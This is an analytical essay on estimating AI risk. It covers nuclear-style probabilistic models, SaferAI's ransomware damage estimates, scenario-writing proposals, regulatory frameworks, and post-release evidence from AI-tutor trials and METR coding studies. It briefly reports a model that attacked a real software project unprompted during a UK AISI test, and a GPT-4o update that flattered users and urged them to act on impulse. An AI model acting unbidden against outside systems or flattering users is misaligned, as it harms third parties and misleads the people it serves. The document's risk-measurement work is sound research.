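A safety margin guards against misjudging what a model can do. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a developer or regulator also needs to know how often the model's abilities would lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. A few research groups have tried to estimate both with methods largely from nuclear engineering.

### The nuclear precedent

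In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version of the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex machine. A fault tree starts with the accident, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching each time a safety system works or fails. The engineers gave each branch a probability, which let them use fairly common failures to estimate the chance of an accident too rare to count.

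Three years later, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but criticised the numbers. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let coolant escape from a reactor, and operators' mistakes turned the small leak into a partial meltdown. The study had treated small leaks and human error as important dangers, so the accident revived interest in the method. Regulators and plant owners gradually adopted it, and in 1995 the Commission made its wider use official policy.

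The method was workable for reactors because engineers could specify most of the ways a plant might fail and put limits on the consequences. A plant has a fixed design and a known quantity of radioactive material. It also shares many parts with other plants, so engineers can count how often each part fails and improve their estimates every year. Even so, they did not anticipate the candle that started the Browns Ferry fire. Jackson and colleagues argue that these conditions do not hold for frontier AI, which has general abilities and operates in open-ended surroundings. The chain from an AI model to a harm also includes people who adapt, such as a criminal who, unlike a valve, looks for the weakest point in a system.

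### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

In December 2025 a team based mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a way of adapting the nuclear method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then break each scenario into four factors:

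expected yearly damage = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the modellers estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step worked, then multiply these chances to get P.

The third step is to estimate all these values for a world without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. The fourth is to choose, for each factor, a benchmark whose scores might indicate how much AI would change it. In the fifth, experts look at a benchmark task and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve that task and every easier one, but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how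 confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer again.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible yearly damage. The distribution can support a claim such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

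This method covers how capability leads to use and how use leads to harm, which capability tests leave out. It also makes every assumption visible. To check their reviewers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch badly wrong numbers, but the test was small, with one reviewer and three numbers, and a plausible-sounding error might still get through.

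### Estimates for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that spies on another. They published one baseline model in full, in which criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

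| Factor, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gave 6.4 per cent for the whole attack. The most likely values therefore imply 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, they would cost $102 million.

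Each factor depends heavily on judgement. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that the main ransomware services had 700 affiliates, and that 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of those got in through a software flaw. That left about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Lower but still plausible percentages left one. Their sources for other factors also disagreed. For example, one security company put the average ransom payment across all victims at about $550,000, and another put it at $2.73 million.

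They checked part of the result against actual ransom payments. If every affiliate in the business earned as much per person as these gangs, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The match is reassuring for the baseline, but ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the comparison does not test the effect of AI.

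To estimate that effect, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. The best results at the time were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The table gives the estimated yearly damage with AI at that level, and with AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
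|---|---|---|---|
| Best of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value, $103 million, can't be compared with the matching baseline figure, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. When Murray and colleagues compared averages instead, AI increased the estimated damage in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

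In the remaining two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Part of the reason was an expectation that the AI of 2025 would cause skilled attackers more trouble than it saved them. The rest came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the computer uses a distribution with the average

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the limits for the number of gangs are 1 and 40 and the most likely value is 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. If the averages of all four factors fell by the same proportion, the estimated damage would fall by 70 per cent even though no best guess had changed.

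A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates that narrowed the ranges. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and each had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, for the ransomware scenario alone. The team therefore also asked the model to play five different experts for all nine scenarios, and used these simulated experts for the results in the table. Where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

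Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they were right, because one model played all five roles and its mistakes probably affected each of them. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage when the AI could solve harder tasks, even though it could still solve the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline and didn't explain why, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

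The benchmarks were a poor match for some factors. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the effect of AI on ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography exercises, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are also out of date, because the first row of the table no longer describes the best AI available. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

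### How errors multiply

A smaller invented example makes it easier to see where such wide ranges come from. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at an attack with four necessary steps, and each step works one time in ten. The expected number of successes is

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

or one a century. If AI doubles the chance of success at two of the steps, this rises to 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, or one every 25 years. Modest help at two steps has quadrupled the risk.

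Now suppose each of the original four probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√4 = 9, where the exponent is the square root of the number of steps. If the errors all go in the same direction, none cancel, and the factor is 3⁴ = 81.

| Errors in the four steps | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
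|---|---|---|
| Independent | One success in 900 years | One in 11 years |
| All in the same direction | One in 8,100 years | One in 15 months |

A regulator who would tolerate one such attack in 1,000 years could conclude from the first range that the risk is too high, but could not tell from the second range whether it is.

For AI, errors are likely to be in the same direction, because if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, they will underestimate its help at every step. Murray and colleagues leave this possibility out of their models, but expect that it would outweigh every other factor if they included it. They also do not model how a higher success rate might attract more attackers. If quadrupling the success rate in the example attracted twice as many attempts, there would be 0.08 successes a year rather than 0.04.

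Including every correlation between factors quickly becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which they say is rarely justified.

Comparisons are more robust than absolute figures. If all four original probabilities are three times too high, both 0.01 and 0.04 are 81 times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by four. This supports Murray and colleagues' view that their models are useful for deciding which defences to improve first. But the ratio depends on the estimate with the least data behind it, that AI doubles the chance of success at two steps.

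The method assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions push its estimates up. If safeguards kept nine in ten attackers from using those abilities, the added risk might be only a tenth as large. Experts' difficulty in allowing for rare, enormous losses pushes the estimates down. Suppose 999 attacks cost $0.8 million each and the thousandth spreads around the world and costs $10 billion. The average loss is then $10.8 million per attack, more than 13 times the typical loss.

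### Outcomes missing from the list

A probability model can also leave out a way for harm to happen. Engineers can allow for this with a "leak" term, which gives some probability to causes they have not modelled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. Omissions matter more when the calculated risk is small. The four-step attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If attackers also had an unlisted method that worked once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts a year at each would produce an average of 0.11 successes, 11 times the calculated rate.

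Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI poses a more basic problem than a lack of data, because no one has yet thought of some of the possible harms and so no one can assign them a probability. When a company tests a new drug, by contrast, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs to treat. They also warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

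Carpenter and colleagues base their remedy on an exercise in American terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

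They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round moves one event from the third group to the second. Someone who does not take part will think of an imagined danger only with some probability π, and so will underestimate the expected yearly loss by an average of

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly frequency of the event and ξ is its average cost. For an event that happens once in 50 years, costs $50 billion and has a 25 per cent chance of occurring to an ordinary analyst, the missing amount is 0.75 × 0.02 × $50 billion, or $750 million a year.

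This formula compares the analyst's estimates with the underwriters' estimates rather than with the true values, so it shows a benefit only if the underwriters are about right on average. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses cancel out. The Atlanta exercise is weak support for that assumption, because insurers mainly estimated losses, not the probability of an attack. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers near a street corner, but it has no comparable records for estimating how likely a terrorist is to succeed with the help of an AI model.

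Writing scenarios is still worthwhile, because people can investigate and prepare for a danger once it has been named. But Carpenter and colleagues concede that scenarios cannot cover events nobody has imagined, and that analysts who speculate a great deal may become overconfident that they have covered everything.

Dangers that experts have foreseen can also be left out of the calculation. Experts had suggested to Murray and colleagues that an AI agent might be the attacker. The team favoured historically common attacks, reasoning that novel ones were probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, and all nine of its scenarios have a human attacker. Seven months after the team's risk models were published, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test, although nobody had asked it to. No harm resulted, so the team may have been right about the size of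 the risk, but its models do not estimate the probability of this kind of attack.

### Problems that researchers consider open

Two papers from 2026 collect the unsolved problems. Several people who built the SaferAI models helped write these papers, which means much of the criticism comes from inside the field.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) sorts the problems into three types: those on which scientists disagree, those where AI does not fit established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it. The second type arises at the start of an assessment. Safety standards usually require a manufacturer to define a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine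 it with. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse were immature and that most organisations did not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer needs such a list to take the first of Murray and colleagues' six steps.

Jackson and colleagues published theirs in September, after a workshop with 22 experts. They focus on the numbers that go into the models. Benchmarks can show that an ability exists, but are poor evidence of how often people would use it or what damage they would do. Records of past incidents rarely show whether AI played a part. Experts can fill the gaps, but collecting their judgements is slow and costly, and they also struggle without data to start from.

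Modellers may also lose their baseline, the level of risk without AI, which they need to calculate how much AI adds. As more criminals use AI in ways investigators cannot see, there will be fewer attacks that anyone can confidently say were carried out without it. Researchers might then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI, as developers do in human uplift trials before release. Such trials can measure how much AI helps with a task but not how many people would attempt a crime.

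Researchers also disagree on how to build the models. Jackson, Raman and others have proposed representing the whole contest between attackers and defenders as one network of causes, instead of modelling attacks one at a time. This includes defences, which the SaferAI models largely leave out. But the number of probabilities to estimate for a factor doubles with each yes-or-no cause it depends on, so a factor with ten such causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Standard networks of this kind also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

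### What laws require and what developers state

Regulators have started to ask for risk estimates before researchers agree on how to make them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks. It calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

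California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law's threshold as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The threshold specifies how severe the harm must be but sets no numerical probability. The ransomware model would be of little use in applying it, because the model adds up many attacks that each cost less than $1 million and does not estimate the chance of a single disaster.

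As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises that are very hard to break, such as keeping risk "acceptable", rather than set precise limits that the state could enforce.

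The frameworks companies had published by 2025 were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company would accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only what companies published, so some may have had clearer limits internally.

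US aviation regulation sets a numerical tolerance for risk. Murray and colleagues cite the rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. The rule is useful because manufacturers can estimate failure rates from tests of parts and from millions of flights. An AI company that adopted a similar limit could not currently show that it was meeting it, because estimates vary by a factor of 200. That uncertainty is an understandable reason not to promise a particular figure, but a weaker reason not to state what level of risk the company considers tolerable, since it makes that judgement whenever it releases a model.

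### Whether a poor number is better than a vague judgement

The modellers' main reply to their critics is that people can find and correct mistakes in a number. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures stay the same, Murray and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence against the model and review its assumptions. Published estimates also show where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may discover that one expects 20 gangs and the other 2,000. The Bayesian argument, that people who must act will rely on some probability anyway, is weaker because it gives no reason to write the probability down.

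The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports the reply. The study published error bounds, which allowed the reviewers of 1978 to conclude that the bounds were too narrow. They would have had much less to correct if the study had only said that reactors were safe.

How quickly a model can be corrected depends on how precise its prediction is and how often the event happens. The ransomware estimate is so wide that yearly damage of either $10 million or $1.7 billion would be consistent with it. Cybercrime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the sources that Murray and colleagues used, the average payout to affiliates of LockBit, a large ransomware group, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted its operations. A model of total damage could therefore be badly wrong for years before anyone could tell from the statistics.

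Individual factors are easier to test. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, and then compare the predictions with the results. Security companies that see large numbers of attacks could check whether attempts become more frequent or particular steps succeed more often. For common crimes, modellers could gradually build the kind of record that nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves.

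The same process would be far too slow for the rare disasters that are the laws' main focus. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks at least puts an upper limit on how often they happen. But this limit is loose, because thirty years without an attack of a given kind would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as one every ten years. Most of those years would also have passed before attackers had access to capable AI.

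## Effects on society observed only after release

Risk models for cybercrime start with how much an AI helps an attacker, which testers can measure. Many other effects of AI depend on how teachers, employers and governments use a model, and on how they adapt when everyone else uses it too, so no test of the model alone can show them.

AI tutoring is a well-studied example. Language models can teach well in controlled conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and tested them before and after on material for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones. But in other randomised trials, run in ordinary schools and universities, the effects ranged from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

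### Trials of AI tutors in real classrooms

The trial in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks leading questions instead of giving solutions. Teachers planned the Gemini lessons themselves, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and led a class discussion afterwards. The researchers asked these teachers to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all, and 69 per cent of students reached that total. Teachers in the other classrooms received the same training but taught as usual.

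Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The effect grew by about 0.2 with each standard deviation of initial ability, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student one below average about 0.06.

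*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, but it was mostly up to students to ask it for help.

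The programme raised scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. This comparison is indirect because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, but records of how students used the tutor support it. Nearly all of them tried it, but in the second year the typical student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

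Students with access to an AI tutor did worse in a study at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They randomly gave half the instructors a study assistant, built on GPT-4o, that drew on each course's materials. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

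The assistant itself seems unlikely to have caused this loss of 0.37 standard deviations, because only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used it. If the whole loss had come from them, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 per cent. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the result for this reason alone. He adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, so most students who used it got direct answers. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the losses also appeared among students who had access but never used the assistant.

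Access could have had an indirect effect. For example, an official assistant may have suggested to students that using AI was acceptable, and they also had private tools such as ChatGPT. Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers randomised instructors, not students. When people come in groups, the information in a sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. There were about 79 students per instructor. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, the factor would be 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. A few strict graders in one group could then noticeably change the result.

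In November 2026 a larger university trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray et al., 2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. The tools included coaches that ask questions, practice exams, and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

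| Trial | How students got the AI | How much they used it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google & Fab AI, Sierra Leone | In lessons their teachers planned and led | 69 per cent reached 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | One click away during practice | In 17 per cent of sessions with a mistake (typical student) | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Through the course website | 15 per cent used it at least once | −0.37 |
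| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | In tools their instructors designed | Unevenly, according to instructors | +0.32 |

### What differed between the trials

The table suggests that AI helps most when a teacher builds it into the work and least when students merely have access to it. But the trials differed in many other ways. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so Gemini may have had weaker teaching to improve on. Students there also used newer models than students in Maryland did. The Maryland trial measured course grades, which can depend on homework and participation, while the trial at 19 universities used supervised exams. Li and colleagues credit their result to instructors designing their own tools, but every class in their trial had either such a tool or none, so they could not compare these tools with a standard chatbot.

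Stronger evidence comes from a university in Chile, where Gallegos changed only how students used an AI assistant. Guidance on using it to learn for the final exam raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. The effect was almost as large as that of introducing Gemini in Sierra Leone.

A developer that fully understood its model's teaching ability still could not have predicted these results without knowing how teachers would use the model. The four trials' results also vary too much for an actuary to calculate risk from them as a group. Their average effect is about +0.07, which is close to the result in Tennessee but far from the other three.

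### Why the setting matters so much

Some effects of language models appear only after release, and Ganguli and colleagues gave one reason in 2022 when they described the models as open-ended. People can type anything into a model, so some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to try the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on an adapted version of GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

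Testers can reduce this problem by trying more inputs, but that would not help with the effects described in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all changed society by changing how people organise and pass on information. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and people who rely on that number act differently. Someone who examined a printing press very carefully could work out how many pages it would print in an hour, but could not predict the Enlightenment from that examination.

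Farrell and colleagues also argued that large models are not intelligent agents and that scaling would not make them so. This claim has become harder to defend, since models now carry out long tasks on their own, and one attacked a real software project during a test. But the comparison with print and markets does not depend on this claim, because a model that acts on its own can still change how a school or a profession works.

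Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) argued that experts using conventional prediction methods cannot settle the most important questions about a technology, including who will be affected and how people should live with what nobody can foresee. She wanted governments to examine how experts frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how benefits and harms are distributed, and how society learns from experience. In the tutor trials, the students in Sierra Leone who were already ahead gained most, and the estimated losses in Maryland were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. A school trying to narrow the gap between its students could therefore be worse off with a tutor that raised the average.

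### An update that pleased users too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

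According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the update's sycophancy, and nobody had told the human testers to look for it. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The users given the update liked it, and OpenAI released it.

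Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update included several changes that each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with users.

The GPT-4o sycophancy case is weaker evidence than it seems that some effects cannot be found by any test. A developer can measure sycophancy before release, for example by telling the model something false and counting how often it agrees. OpenAI did not have sycophancy on its list of problems that could block a release. Such a test could not measure how months of flattery affect a person's decisions and friendships. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not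 fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Programmers who expected to work faster

According to Fortune, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 to work on software projects they already knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so METR could be fairly sure that AI did not help them in this setting, but much less sure how much it slowed them down.

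A coding benchmark could not have shown METR's finding, because it measures whether the model solves a problem, not how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting and correcting the result. METR could not have found it by asking the programmers either. User surveys are a cheap way to monitor a product after release, but here they would have indicated the opposite effect.

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Dubach reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who had taken part before finished 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had kept some tasks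 out of the experiment because they wanted to use AI for them.

Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time a programmer needs for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't change the rest, so the average saving is 25 per cent. If the programmer withholds 40 of the tasks AI speeds up from the experiment, only 10 of the remaining 60 get faster, and the experiment will show an average saving of about 8 per cent. METR still thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more, according to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*.

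The first result was therefore probably out of date within a year, and METR could not measure the new effect properly because the tools had become so popular.

### What staged release and monitoring can measure

Most of these effects became known because somebody measured them, which suggests a reply on behalf of calculability. A developer can release a model to a small group first, watch how people use it, run field trials, and widen access only if the results are good. This is close to the gradual introduction that van de Poel recommends. The harm done before anyone corrects a problem is roughly

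r × N × t

where r is the rate of harm per user per month, N is the number of users, and t is the number of months it takes to notice the problem and reverse it. Suppose a model harms one user in 10,000 each month and the developer needs two months to notice and withdraw it. Releasing it to 5 million people would harm about 1,000 of them. Releasing it at once to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, by the count in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, would harm about 100,000.

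The University of Maryland followed this approach and was more careful than most institutions have been. Barshay (2026) recounts in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The university postponed the wider release after seeing the results. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the provost as saying that the study had produced no clear findings, so the university was acting on a warning it could not yet explain.

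Field trials can also be quick. The one in Sierra Leone ended in December 2025, and its results came out the following May. With enough such trials, a school might eventually be able to estimate what a tutor would do for its classes by looking up results from similar ones, much as an insurer looks up similar buildings.

Usage data costs much less than a trial but is easy to misread. Barshay describes an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins, which a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less. They may simply have been more motivated, and a company looking only at its own records could not tell whether the tutor had helped. The A/B tests of GPT-4o had a proper comparison group and accurately showed that people liked the new version,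 but this was the wrong thing to measure because the version's appeal was part of the problem.

A small first release also cannot reveal effects that depend on how many people have the tool. Suppose an AI would double the number of papers that scientific journals receive if every researcher had it. Even if no single paper were harmful, the total could overwhelm editors and reviewers. If only 1 per cent of researchers had the AI, submissions would rise by 1 per cent, and editors would probably not notice. The developer could widen access in steps, but, as in the dilemma Collingridge described, the strain might become obvious only when most researchers already relied on the tool and would object to losing it.

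### Learning by exposing people

With all these methods, researchers learn what a technology does by letting people use it. The methods can make a harm measurable only after it has begun, and a risk discovered this way was not calculable beforehand. The better these methods work, the more frontier AI resembles van de Poel's description of an experimental technology being introduced responsibly into society. Mollen (2025) argues in *LLMs beyond the lab* that exposing language models to real settings yields knowledge that neither laboratory tests nor anticipation can provide.

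Mollen also worries that research in real settings can harm the people involved, and that companies may keep what they learn private. An ethics committee approved the trial in Sierra Leone, and parents, teachers and students consented to it. Companies usually don't seek comparable approval or consent before updating a chatbot, and outsiders rarely see the companies' data.

Experience with an AI system is also less useful for predicting future effects if the system soon changes. The Maryland researchers tested an assistant based on a 2024 model, and by the time they reported in October 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model six weeks into the trial. The researchers defended this as realistic, since any classroom would use the latest version, but it means that their result doesn't measure the effect of any one model. Kroes had raised the same problem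 about experiments that change while they are running. Lessons about how to organise teaching may carry over to new models better than measurements of a particular product.

Withdrawing a model stops further harm but does not undo what has already happened. OpenAI started reversing its sycophantic update after only three days because users complained at once and the company controlled every copy. Anyone who left a job or stopped taking medicine in those three days because the model encouraged it would still have faced the consequences. If the harm takes years to appear, as a gradual loss of skill might, t in the formula is measured in years. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even a release to a small group could be too large.

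The broadest effects may never have a comparison group. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will make culture more uniform, since models are more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare. A researcher could compare essays by students who use AI with essays by students who don't, but the non-users also read and watch what the users produce. METR already has trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, and within a few years it may be just as hard to find people unaffected by it.
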